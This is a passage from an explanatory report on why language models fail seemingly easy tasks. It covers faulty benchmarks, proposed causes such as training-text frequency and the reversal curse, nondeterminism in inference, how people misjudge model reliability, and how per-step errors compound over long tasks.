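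Lawsen found a subtler mismatch in the block-stacking puzzle. The prompt required the shortest possible solution, but the checking program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions would have done extra work that didn't improve its score. The revised paper's prompt drops this requirement.

### Wrong answer keys

The faults in these two tests affected whole groups of questions. Ordinary benchmarks also contain scattered errors, such as a wrong answer in the key or a question with a missing fact. These errors matter more as models improve.

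Suppose 3% of a benchmark's questions have faults that cause every answer to be marked wrong. A model that gets 70% of the other questions right will have about 32% of its answers marked wrong, less than a tenth of them because of faulty questions. A model that gets 99% of the other questions right will have about 4% marked wrong, about three quarters of them because of faulty questions. So when a strong model misses a few easy questions on an old benchmark, faults in the benchmark are a likely cause.

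Vendrow and colleagues (2025) removed faulty questions from benchmarks and examined the errors that remained. This makes it possible to test whether a model is dependable on easy questions, which a score a few points below 100% can't show when some questions are faulty. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites their work for the broader finding that popular benchmarks measure capability but not reliability.

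Tests of agents (models that act through tools over many steps) can have much higher rates of faults. In the airline part of tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 24 of the 50 tasks contained errors. If no agent could pass those 24 as scored, a perfect agent would get 52% and might look mediocre. Faults can also inflate a score, when the scorer accepts an outcome that it should reject, so a score on the uncorrected tasks may be too low or too high.

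### A checklist for reported failures

Before accepting that a model has failed an easy task, a reader can check six things:

1. Does the question have one correct answer? The best evidence is that people who try it independently agree. The disputed "all" and "some" questions in CRTBench may fail this check, and the six-pair river crossing certainly does.
2. Is there a control question? It should keep everything except the supposed difficulty, as the neutral clauses with the same numbers did. Without one, the added length or the extra numbers could be responsible for the drop.
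3. Did the model have enough room to answer? The token limit has to cover the reasoning as well as the final answer. If the model failed far below the limit, as it did with eight disks, lack of room is probably not the reason.
4. Did the testers repeat the question? One wrong answer may be bad luck, and even ten failures in a row don't prove that the model always fails.
5. Is the scoring sound? Someone should read a sample of the answers marked wrong, especially if another model did the marking, as the automatic judge that Li and colleagues tried shows.
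6. Which model was it, and at what setting? The report should give the exact version, the date and the reasoning effort, which made a large difference to GPT-5.4-mini on CRTBench.

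## What causes the failures that remain?

Some failures remain after all of these checks. GPT-4 missed one version of the Alice question almost every time and solved another almost every time, and no fault in the question explains the difference. Researchers have proposed several causes for such failures, with much better evidence for some than for others. More than one cause may contribute to a single wrong answer.

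### Training on common text

Before developers train a model to answer questions, they train it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that this early training still affects how the model performs other tasks. The model has had more practice at a task that appears often in the training text than at an equally simple task that appears rarely.

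Their clearest example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding means moving every letter back by the same number, so a person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2. GPT-4's accuracy was 82% for a shift of 1 and 76% for a shift of 3, but 2% for a shift of 2.

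In a large sample of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on these three and below 3% on the other 22. Reading tokens instead of letters can't be the reason, since that would affect every shift, and GPT-4 also spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly. (Frequency doesn't explain everything either. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the sample, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3.)

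In one test, GPT-4 correctly sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which comes up about 150 times less often in web text. With numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% and 80%, so sorting backwards isn't hard in itself.

The answer's own rarity matters too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, by which the best answer is the one that maximises

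P(coded message given answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the candidate is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, only the correct answer fits, so the second factor makes no difference. But suppose an imperfect decoder gives the correct but unusual sentence a fit of 0.6 and a wrong but ordinary one a fit of 0.1. If the ordinary sentence is ten times as likely, the products are in the ratio 0.6 to 1, so the decoder chooses the wrong sentence. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake when it decoded the unusual name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models performed this calculation, not that they actually do.

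A preference for familiar text might also explain why models gave the original solutions to famous puzzles that researchers had edited. But the claim is only that rare forms are harder for models, not impossible, and in most of the tests models had to answer immediately.

Reasoning removes much of the difference. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview. GPT-4 had scored 76% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 3% at forming them from the second letters. o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%.

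The gap came back when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more reasoning tokens for unlikely answers, which suggests that they took more work even when it got them right. With reasoning, the gap apparently appears on harder questions than before. Newer models may show it only on questions that are harder still, but we can't tell from results on a 2024 model.

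### Facts that work in one direction

Next-token training can also teach a model a fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. When the training sentences put the description first, the model gave the correct name for 96.7% of descriptions but the correct description for only 0.1% of names. When the sentences put the name first, it gave the correct description for 50% of names but the correct name for none of the descriptions. Given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the same data.

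Language models probably fail to reverse facts because training on "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" gives them practice at predicting the name from the description, but not the description from the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. It found that GLM, which learns by filling gaps from the text around them, scored about 80% on a test where Llama scored 0%. More data may not fix the problem, because rare facts may appear in only one order however much text a developer collects. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on reversed text as well, while keeping names intact.

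Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real facts. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those same parents, it named the child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and the model may have learned to withhold information about private individuals.

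The reversal curse affects facts that a model has to recall from training. GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt. So the curse can't explain failures on the Alice question or the ordering puzzles, which supply the facts.

### Stored but out of reach

A model that can't answer a reversed question may lack the fact or be unable to retrieve it. To distinguish these cases, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If the model succeeded at either task in more than half of its runs, they counted the fact as stored.

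Then they took the text away and asked four questions, with two wordings for each direction. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it got all four right, again in more than half of its runs.

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning, and still failed on 11% to 12% with it. Reversed questions were harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reversed questions were no harder when the researchers offered four answers to choose from. The models could recognise some answers that they couldn't produce, which suggests that they had stored the link between the two names. Reasoning cut GPT-5's gap between directions from 9 points to 2.

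Rarity mattered even more. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited pages and recalled 84.6% of those stored facts without reasoning. For the least-visited pages, it had stored 94.5% of facts and recalled 63.3% of those without reasoning.

Wording, however, had no detectable effect in any of 104 comparisons, which fits the earlier evidence on paraphrases. But Calderon and colleagues compared the overall distribution of scores for each wording, so changes in individual answers could have cancelled out.

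The gap between storing and knowing also comes partly from how the terms are defined, because a fact counts as stored after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would count as knowing only 72% of the facts. Questions about the same fact are surely not independent, so this calculation overstates the effect. The differences between directions and between common and rare facts are more reliable findings, because each comparison applies the same standard to both groups.

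### Small changes that grow inside the network

In April 2026, Han, Rizk and Santosh, in *Fragile Reasoning*, looked inside three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They made one change to each of 677 grade-school problems, either replacing the names or rewriting a number, such as "$5" as "5 dollars". The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved in the original form but missed in the changed one:

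| Model | New names | New number format | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 28.8 |

These rates are surprisingly high. The Llama model that Ariyani and colleagues trained lost less than two points when the names changed, although it was solving a different kind of puzzle. Han and colleagues count only answers that changed from right to wrong, so their figures are larger than the overall drop in accuracy if other answers changed from wrong to right. A new number format might also change how a model writes its answer, and a scoring program could then mark a correct answer wrong.

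The models process text through a stack of 28 or 32 layers. To find where the answers diverged, the researchers read off which token the model would choose if it stopped at each layer. In Mistral-7B, the two versions of a problem first disagreed at layer 9.1 on average when the answer flipped and at layer 11.6 when it didn't. The difference between the versions then grew through the later layers in the flipped cases but stayed small in the others. A large difference at the last layer is nearly the same thing as a changed answer, so the early layers are more interesting, but they predict flips poorly. The best measure ranked a flipped problem above a stable one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

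In activation patching, researchers save a layer's internal values while the model processes the original problem, then use them to replace the corresponding values while it processes the changed one. If this restores the right answer, the failure depends on information that passes through that layer.

Patching at some layer rescued 43 of 60 failures in Llama-3-8B, but only 3 of 60 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. Han and colleagues conclude that the failures are localized within Llama-3-8B but spread out within the other two models. The zero for Qwen2.5-7B is odd, because overwriting the changed words at an early layer should nearly restore the original problem and recover at least a few answers. Perhaps the two texts didn't line up, since "$5" and "5 dollars" can have different numbers of tokens. Even in Llama-3-8B, the best repair method fixed only 12.2% of the failures.

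There is little reason to expect these results to transfer to the strongest models. Even three models of almost the same size failed in three different ways. Stronger models also write out long reasoning, which gives them a chance to recover from a bad step. o4-mini's scores hardly moved when Golsefid changed the surface details of the same kind of problem. Outsiders can't run the test on closed models, because patching requires access to a model's internal values.

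### Less work on longer problems

A model may also use a sound method on small problems and stop using it on larger ones. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a list of rules for building strings of symbols and asked whether the rules could produce a given string. In a tiny example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, B becomes E F, and C, D, E and F become t43, t51, t66 and t72, respectively. These rules produce only "t43 t51 t66 t72", so the answer for "t51 t43 t66 t72" is no.

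The real tests used strings of up to 50 symbols and up to 500 rules that each expand one symbol into two. The rules were randomly generated, so the models almost certainly hadn't seen them before. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4%, and no other model exceeded 64%. With the largest sets of rules, every model scored near chance.

Standard methods for this task need work proportional to the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes eight times the work. As the strings grew, the models' token use rose to a peak of about a tenth of the limit and then fell.

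Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, the models often applied the rules step by step. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from features such as the string's length. One response gave the correct answer for a wrong reason, rejecting a string because it lacked a symbol that wasn't in the rules.

OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so for those models the researchers infer the same change from the falling token counts. Accuracy fell too, so the models probably had not just found a quicker method. The study does not explain why the models cut their work short. Training that favours brief answers might be the cause, or the models may be unable to follow the method beyond a certain point.

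Shojaee and colleagues saw a similar drop in reasoning as their puzzles grew. Both studies tested models from the first half of 2025. GPT-5.4 at high effort later handled lists of 1,024 people almost perfectly, so a higher effort setting may delay the decline. However, the shortcut in those lists makes them much easier than Petty's task.

### Rounding errors in the server

These causes explain why some questions are harder than others, but not why a model can answer the same question differently at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues (Thinking Machines' blog *Connectionism*, September 2025), attributes most of this variation to the changing batch sizes described earlier. Many people had instead blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order.

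Batch size matters because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

The software that runs a model splits the many long sums in its calculations into blocks, and the split affects how the results are rounded. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests processed together. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in the calculations behind someone's answer.

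The rounding usually matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but the rest of the text can then diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect at temperature zero under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. A small distilled reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points, or almost three of the 30 problems. Using a number format that keeps more digits almost eliminated the variation.

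A model's answer can be the same on every run and still depend on an arbitrary technical choice, such as the number format used in its calculations. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a model with 1.1 billion parameters produced the same text every time within one number format, but two common 16-bit formats gave identical text for only 41% of prompts. Rounding can't explain GPT-4's swings on the Alice question, though, because tiny errors change an answer only when the top options are almost equally likely, and a model that is wrong almost every time gives the wrong answer a much higher probability.

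### Pattern matching or imperfect reasoning?

Some researchers take such failures as evidence that language models only match patterns. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) defends a version of this view, arguing that logical-looking output reflects regularities in the training data, because training makes a model's next-token probabilities resemble that data but does not enforce logic.

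Højer proposes two measurements. The first is how far the model's probabilities move when a prompt changes but its logic doesn't. If "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the distance is 0.2. The second is how far the probability of a valid conclusion falls short of 1. But he adds that even excellent results would only show that a model's predictions are stable, so on his view no score on these measures could establish that a model reasons. The dispute is therefore partly about what "reasoning" means.

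His mathematical description doesn't settle it either. He treats a model as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one, but the same description fits any program with limited memory, including one that proves theorems by strict logic.

The two claims become testable if "matching patterns" means that success depends on resemblance to the training text, and "reasoning imperfectly" means that a model carries out the right steps but sometimes slips. They then predict different results:

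| Test | Matching patterns | Reasoning imperfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Make the task's form rarer but keep the steps the same | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays about the same |
| Use rules invented for the test | Accuracy is near chance | Accuracy is high on short problems |
| Make the problem longer | Valid steps give way to guesses | Steps stay valid, with occasional slips |

GPT-4's results on shift ciphers fit the middle column, but the evidence from invented rules points the other way. GPT-4.1-mini worked out a correct derivation for a five-symbol string from rules it had almost certainly never seen, and the best models judged syllogisms about "blargs" and "zimons" almost perfectly. With longer strings, the GPT-4.1 models went back to guessing. o1-preview falls in between, since rarity hurt it mainly on the harder tasks. Neither claim holds for language models in general, because the same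 model can apply a rule to a short problem and fall back on superficial cues in a long one.

A model's written reasoning may not be good evidence of why it fails, even when the model appears to notice a mistake and change its plan. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such changes were uncommon in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and that accuracy was typically lower when they occurred. The changes may not have caused the lower accuracy, since models may change plans mostly on problems they were going to fail. The written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer. Patching could test that computation more directly by checking whether the same internal step handles a rule in every wording.

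Comparing common and rare forms of one task is easier, and it works on closed models. The o1-preview study shows that the tasks have to be hard enough to produce errors, because the effect of rarity can't be measured if a model scores 100% on both forms. That study dates from 2024, and repeating it on a current model would help resolve this dispute more than another average benchmark score would.

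## Does failing an easy task predict failing a hard one?

Whatever happens inside a model, its users see only a few of its answers and have to guess how it will do on the rest. They tend to rely on three inferences:

1. A model that fails an easy task cannot do a hard one.
2. A model that passes a hard task will also manage an easy one.
3. A model that fails reworded questions has an inflated score on the originals.

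If the rules about easy and hard tasks allow no exceptions, they are the same rule, and one model that solves a hard problem but misses an easy one refutes both. As rules of thumb, they can differ a lot. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 pairs of questions, each with one easy question and one hard one:

| | Hard question right | Hard question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question right | 60 | 30 |
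| Easy question wrong | 5 | 5 |

When this model solves the hard question, it also gets the easy one right in 60 out of 65 cases, or 92%. But it gets 90% of easy questions right overall, so a tester who sees it solve the hard question learns almost nothing about whether it will solve the easy one. When it misses the easy question, it misses the hard one half the time, compared with 35% overall, so the easy failure is a weak warning sign.

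Exceptions are easy to find. GPT-5.4's score fell by only 3% on average when Golikov and colleagues scrambled competition mathematics problems, but it chose the right action on only 47% of the everyday questions in which some object has to be at the destination. The two tests may have used different reasoning settings, so the results show uneven ability in GPT-5.4 as a product, but not necessarily at any one setting.

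### Why the inferences work for people

Teachers often infer one ability from another. A student who can differentiate a function can almost certainly add, because schools teach addition first. People who do well at one kind of mental task also tend to do well at others.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) add that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake.

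They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example valid or invalid, with f* as the correct one. A small set of questions is a "keystone" if f* is the only interpretation held by people that gets them all right, so a person who passes must understand the concept. But a model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, pass the same questions and still mislabel other examples. An exam that works well for students can therefore be a poor test of models, even if nobody leaked the questions.

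### Correct definitions, wrong uses

Mancoridis and colleagues tested this with definitions, since people who can define a concept clearly can usually apply it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of each concept, write new ones and edit existing ones. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

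When a model had defined the concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. It also got about 27.5% of the classifications wrong. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

The study did not measure how well people do on the same tasks. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but some tasks were less clear-cut. For example, models had to judge whether posts from an online forum showed a particular psychological bias, and a person who can define the bias might also disagree with the experts' labels.

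The models are also old. When the researchers checked whether models accepted their own examples in a separate conversation, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while the reasoning model o3-mini did so under 2% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself 2% of the time but failed 52% of the editing tasks, so it was usually consistent even though it often applied the concepts incorrectly.

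### What people conclude from one answer

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured these inferences directly. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

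People apparently treat failure on an easy task as evidence about hard ones. In a survey, people didn't change their estimate of how a model would do on one question after seeing its answer to another, for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. A small language model trained on the survey predicted that they would change it 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, seeing a model correctly answer a basic question about colour was unlikely to change anyone's view of how it would do on complex chemistry, but seeing it fail was more likely to.

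These beliefs matter because people choose what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose users give the weaker model 100 arithmetic problems and it gets them all right. The stronger model's multivariable calculus impresses them, so they give it 100 problems of each kind and it gets a third of them wrong. The stronger model makes more mistakes because users trust it with problems it can't solve.

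To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let b be the probability that people give to a right answer. Each question contributes

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

and the researchers rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on the model's mistakes. With α = 1, which suits a user who relies on a model when it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest of eight models, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits a user who needs to be 99% sure, it scored lowest, at 0.379.

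Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. But their estimates come from 500 sampled pairs, with the small language model standing in for people, and the best score at α = 99 was only 0.392. That setting puts so much weight on mistakes that the score is close to the average of 1 − b on the questions a model got wrong. So people would have given both GPT-4 and the top-scoring model slightly over a 60% chance of being right on those questions. These results are weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more, but better evidence that people couldn't tell where any of these models would fail.

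### Are easy questions safe?

Success on hard questions would still be reassuring if models made no errors below some level of difficulty. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for such a level in 32 models released from 2020 to 2023. They tested addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a list, with 15 natural phrasings for each task. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail.

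Models generally did worse on questions that people considered harder, but they also made mistakes on easy ones. The only clear exception was GPT-4, which answered easy and medium science questions almost perfectly. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions.

Some of the "easy" questions were not easy. The study's sample geography questions, such as naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto, all have a difficulty above 90. Anagrams are a better example of an easy task, since unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of only 18. But a model may not process text as individual letters, so an anagram that is easy for people may be hard for it.

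Newer models in the study also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible-sounding wrong answers, and they didn't become much more cautious as questions got harder. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only areas where people checking the answers rarely accepted a wrong one.

Faulty questions explain only some of the errors that models make on easy tasks. After Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), the average number of errors per model on one of them fell from 56.2 to 9.9. But almost every model still made at least one mistake on almost every cleaned benchmark.

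### A college entrance exam for newer models

The closest test of newer models uses mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, collected 339 problems from 2014 to 2025 for which they had the error rates of a large share of the students who took the exam. They count the 148 problems that at most half the students missed as easy, and the 78 that more than three quarters missed as hard. These are the models' percentage scores:

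| Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.8 | 93.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3 | 87.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro's score of 99.4% on this exam means it missed about two problems, so it must have solved at least 146 of the 148 easy ones.

GPT-5.1 made more errors, but they tended to be on problems that students also found hard. Park and colleagues fitted a straight line to its errors, which predicts no errors on problems that fewer than about a quarter of students missed. A fitted line can hide a few isolated mistakes, but the trend is encouraging.

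The exam papers are public, so the models may have trained on them. GPT-5 did no worse on the one exam held after its training data ended, which suggests that memorization doesn't explain its score. That exam is a weaker test for Gemini 3 Pro, whose training data may have ended later.

Reasoning sometimes turned a success on an easy problem into a failure. Of the 204 problems that fewer than 60% of students missed, Qwen3-VL-32B solved 11 when it answered immediately but failed them when it reasoned first. Those 11 are only 5.4% of the easier problems, but they may be about half of the model's immediate successes, since it solved about 22 of all 339 problems that way. Some of those successes could have been lucky guesses, and the model gained far more problems by reasoning than it lost.

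Park and colleagues also claim that models with nearly the same accuracy can fail on opposite kinds of problems, one on problems people find hard and another on problems people find easy. Their evidence is a measure of how much reasoning helps on each kind. Let H be the share of hard problems on which the model's error rate is higher than the students', and E the same share for easy problems. The measure is

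(H without reasoning − H with reasoning) − (E without reasoning − E with reasoning)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores +24.3 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4 scores −4.0, but the measure doesn't show where a model's remaining errors are. Suppose two models both start with H = 100% and, after reasoning, both have H = 5% and E = 1%. If E started at 60% for one and 95% for the other, they score +36 and +1. When a model makes almost no errors with reasoning, its score mostly reflects how it did without reasoning.

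### Ranking models on one question

How hard people find a question explains less of models' accuracy on it than these trends may suggest. On the Korean exam, student error rates account for 18% of the variation between problems in the models' average accuracy with reasoning. Newer results are also mixed. In *EngTrace* (2025), all eleven models scored lower on advanced engineering problems than on easy ones, but the smallest gap was 0.6 points, and only one model's gap was distinguishable from chance on the main statistical test. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol on Dutch word puzzles, both models and people did better when the answer was familiar. But *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that grade short answers, found that models didn't reliably struggle on the questions where human graders disagreed.

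A model's overall rank also poorly predicts which individual questions it will solve. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) gave ten models questions about generated images and displayed a small sample of them. Only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranked seventh overall, solved one of the two hardest questions in that sample, and only GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked fourth, solved the other. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed both.

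Chance could produce this result. If ten models each independently had a 10% chance of solving a question, exactly one of them would solve it about 39% of the time. In a larger example, from the Korean exam, at least 93% of students missed 23 problems. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B solved nine of these and the reasoning version of the 32B model solved six, although the larger model did better on the exam overall. The two models solved only four of the same problems.

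Different models may also fail on different questions. Among the impossible requests in SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues found that the weaker open-weight models mostly failed on the same ones, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with those of other models. They measured overlap as the number of failures two models share, divided by the number of requests that at least one of them failed. A model with few failures can have low overlap on this measure even when another model shares all of them. If one model has 30 failures and another has the same 30 plus 30 more, their overlap is only 0.5. So Claude's low overlap may partly reflect its better score.

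### Comparing models with people

Few of the tests so far measured whether people get the questions right, which is what is supposed to make them easy. In the car wash survey, 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive". GPT-5 chose it at about the same rate, in seven of ten runs. But GPT-5's answers varied between runs of the same model, whereas the survey measured how much people differ from one another. Most of those people might give the same answer every time they were asked.

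A fair comparison also requires giving people and models the same opportunity to do well. GPT-5.1's score of 8.8% on the Korean exam comes from answers that averaged 13 tokens, while students had time to work on paper. But the students had a time limit, and some had multiple-choice questions that the researchers changed to short-answer questions for the models. The student error rates are therefore more useful for ranking the problems by difficulty than for deciding whether a model beats the students.

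Instructions matter for logic questions too. GPT-5.4 may have lost marks on questions with "all" and "some" because it followed a different convention from the answer key. In a fair comparison, people and models would get the same practice examples and the same instructions on which convention to use. If only the people got this help, the test would partly measure the quality of the instructions.

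Some failures that look peculiar to machines may also be common in people. Song and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and others on how models, like people, reason differently about familiar and unfamiliar content. Llama 3.3 70B judged far fewer syllogisms correctly when logic and plausibility conflicted, but we would need human scores on the same arguments to know whether it did worse than people. Without a human baseline, a failure can still show that a model is unsuitable for a job, but it can't show that a person would do better.

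### Does rewording expose an inflated score?

A score is inflated if it overstates how well a model does on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model can fail many reworded questions without having an inflated score. Model B, for example, scored 80% on each wording but got both versions right on only 60% of questions. Its 80% was still an accurate estimate of its average performance.

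*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on ten similar prompts. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88% and Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 40%. The stricter score can be lower even when all ten prompts are equally hard, so these drops don't show that the original prompts were easier. A model with an independent 96% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). GPT-5 did better than that, evidently because its failures were concentrated in certain groups of prompts.

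To check for inflated scores, a tester should compare a model's average accuracy on the original questions and on new ones. Sometimes the new questions are no harder for the model, as when GPT-5.4 without reasoning did better on the rewritten ordering puzzles than on the originals. If average accuracy falls, the original questions may have been in the training data, or the changes may have made the questions harder, as typos do.

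Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much lower on the unpublished Alice puzzle than on the published one. This is the strongest sign of score inflation so far, though the unpublished puzzle may also have been harder.

### Predicting success on one question

A tester who finds "easy" and "hard" too crude could measure what each question demands. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate questions from 0 to "5 or above" on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved while they were away might rate 4 for understanding beliefs and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

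A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in this way, and the researchers used the results of 15 models to estimate each model's ability on the same scales. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail because the question demands level 4 on the second scale, where the model has only level 2, and its high ability on the third scale doesn't make up for that.

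A model can solve a hard mathematics problem but miss an easy everyday question because the two may depend on different abilities. A question can also be harder without requiring more ability. Ten simple sums scored as one question require no more quantitative skill than one sum, but they give the model ten chances to make a mistake, so the researchers rate the amount of work separately. They also rate how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorised a common one.

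The researchers, who published the work in *Nature* in 2026, then trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It made better predictions than two alternatives that learned from the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks not in its training data. This makes the method promising, but its predictions may still not be accurate enough for a job where mistakes have serious consequences.

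The four versions of the Alice question would presumably get almost the same ratings, so the program could not have predicted GPT-4's large swings between them.

A model's own difficulty ratings don't reliably predict its failures either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated problems from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They could identify the hardest problems, but their other ratings were barely related to whether they answered correctly. A misleading detail lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 points, with the largest drop on problems the models had rated as easy. A system that used such ratings to send only "hard" problems to a person would miss many of these errors.

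### What an easy failure means for a particular job

A repeatable failure on a fair, easy question shows that the model can't be relied on to answer that kind of question at that setting. It is a good reason to test the model on other questions with the same demands, but it is weak evidence of how the model will do on questions with different demands.

How much a failure on an easy task matters depends on how often that kind of task comes up in the job. Suppose an assistant gets 47% of questions right when an object has to be at the destination and 99% of all other questions right. At a tyre shop where 30% of customers' questions are of the first kind, it will get 0.3 × 53% + 0.7 × 1%, or about 17%, of all questions wrong. If only 1% are of that kind, as might be true at a bookshop, it will get about 1.5% wrong.

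The tyre shop would learn little from the model's score on a mathematics exam. It should test the model on ordinary questions from its customers, including ones that seem too easy to need checking, with the instructions and reasoning setting it plans to use. A model that fails many of these questions may still be useful for mathematics, but the shop shouldn't let it advise customers unchecked.

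## How do small error rates add up over a long task?

A tyre shop's customers ask separate questions, so a wrong answer to one doesn't affect the rest. In a longer task, the steps depend on each other, so one mistake can spoil the result. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A model that gets 99% of steps right would therefore complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

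To find how long a task can be for a given chance of success s, set pⁿ equal to s and solve for n:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

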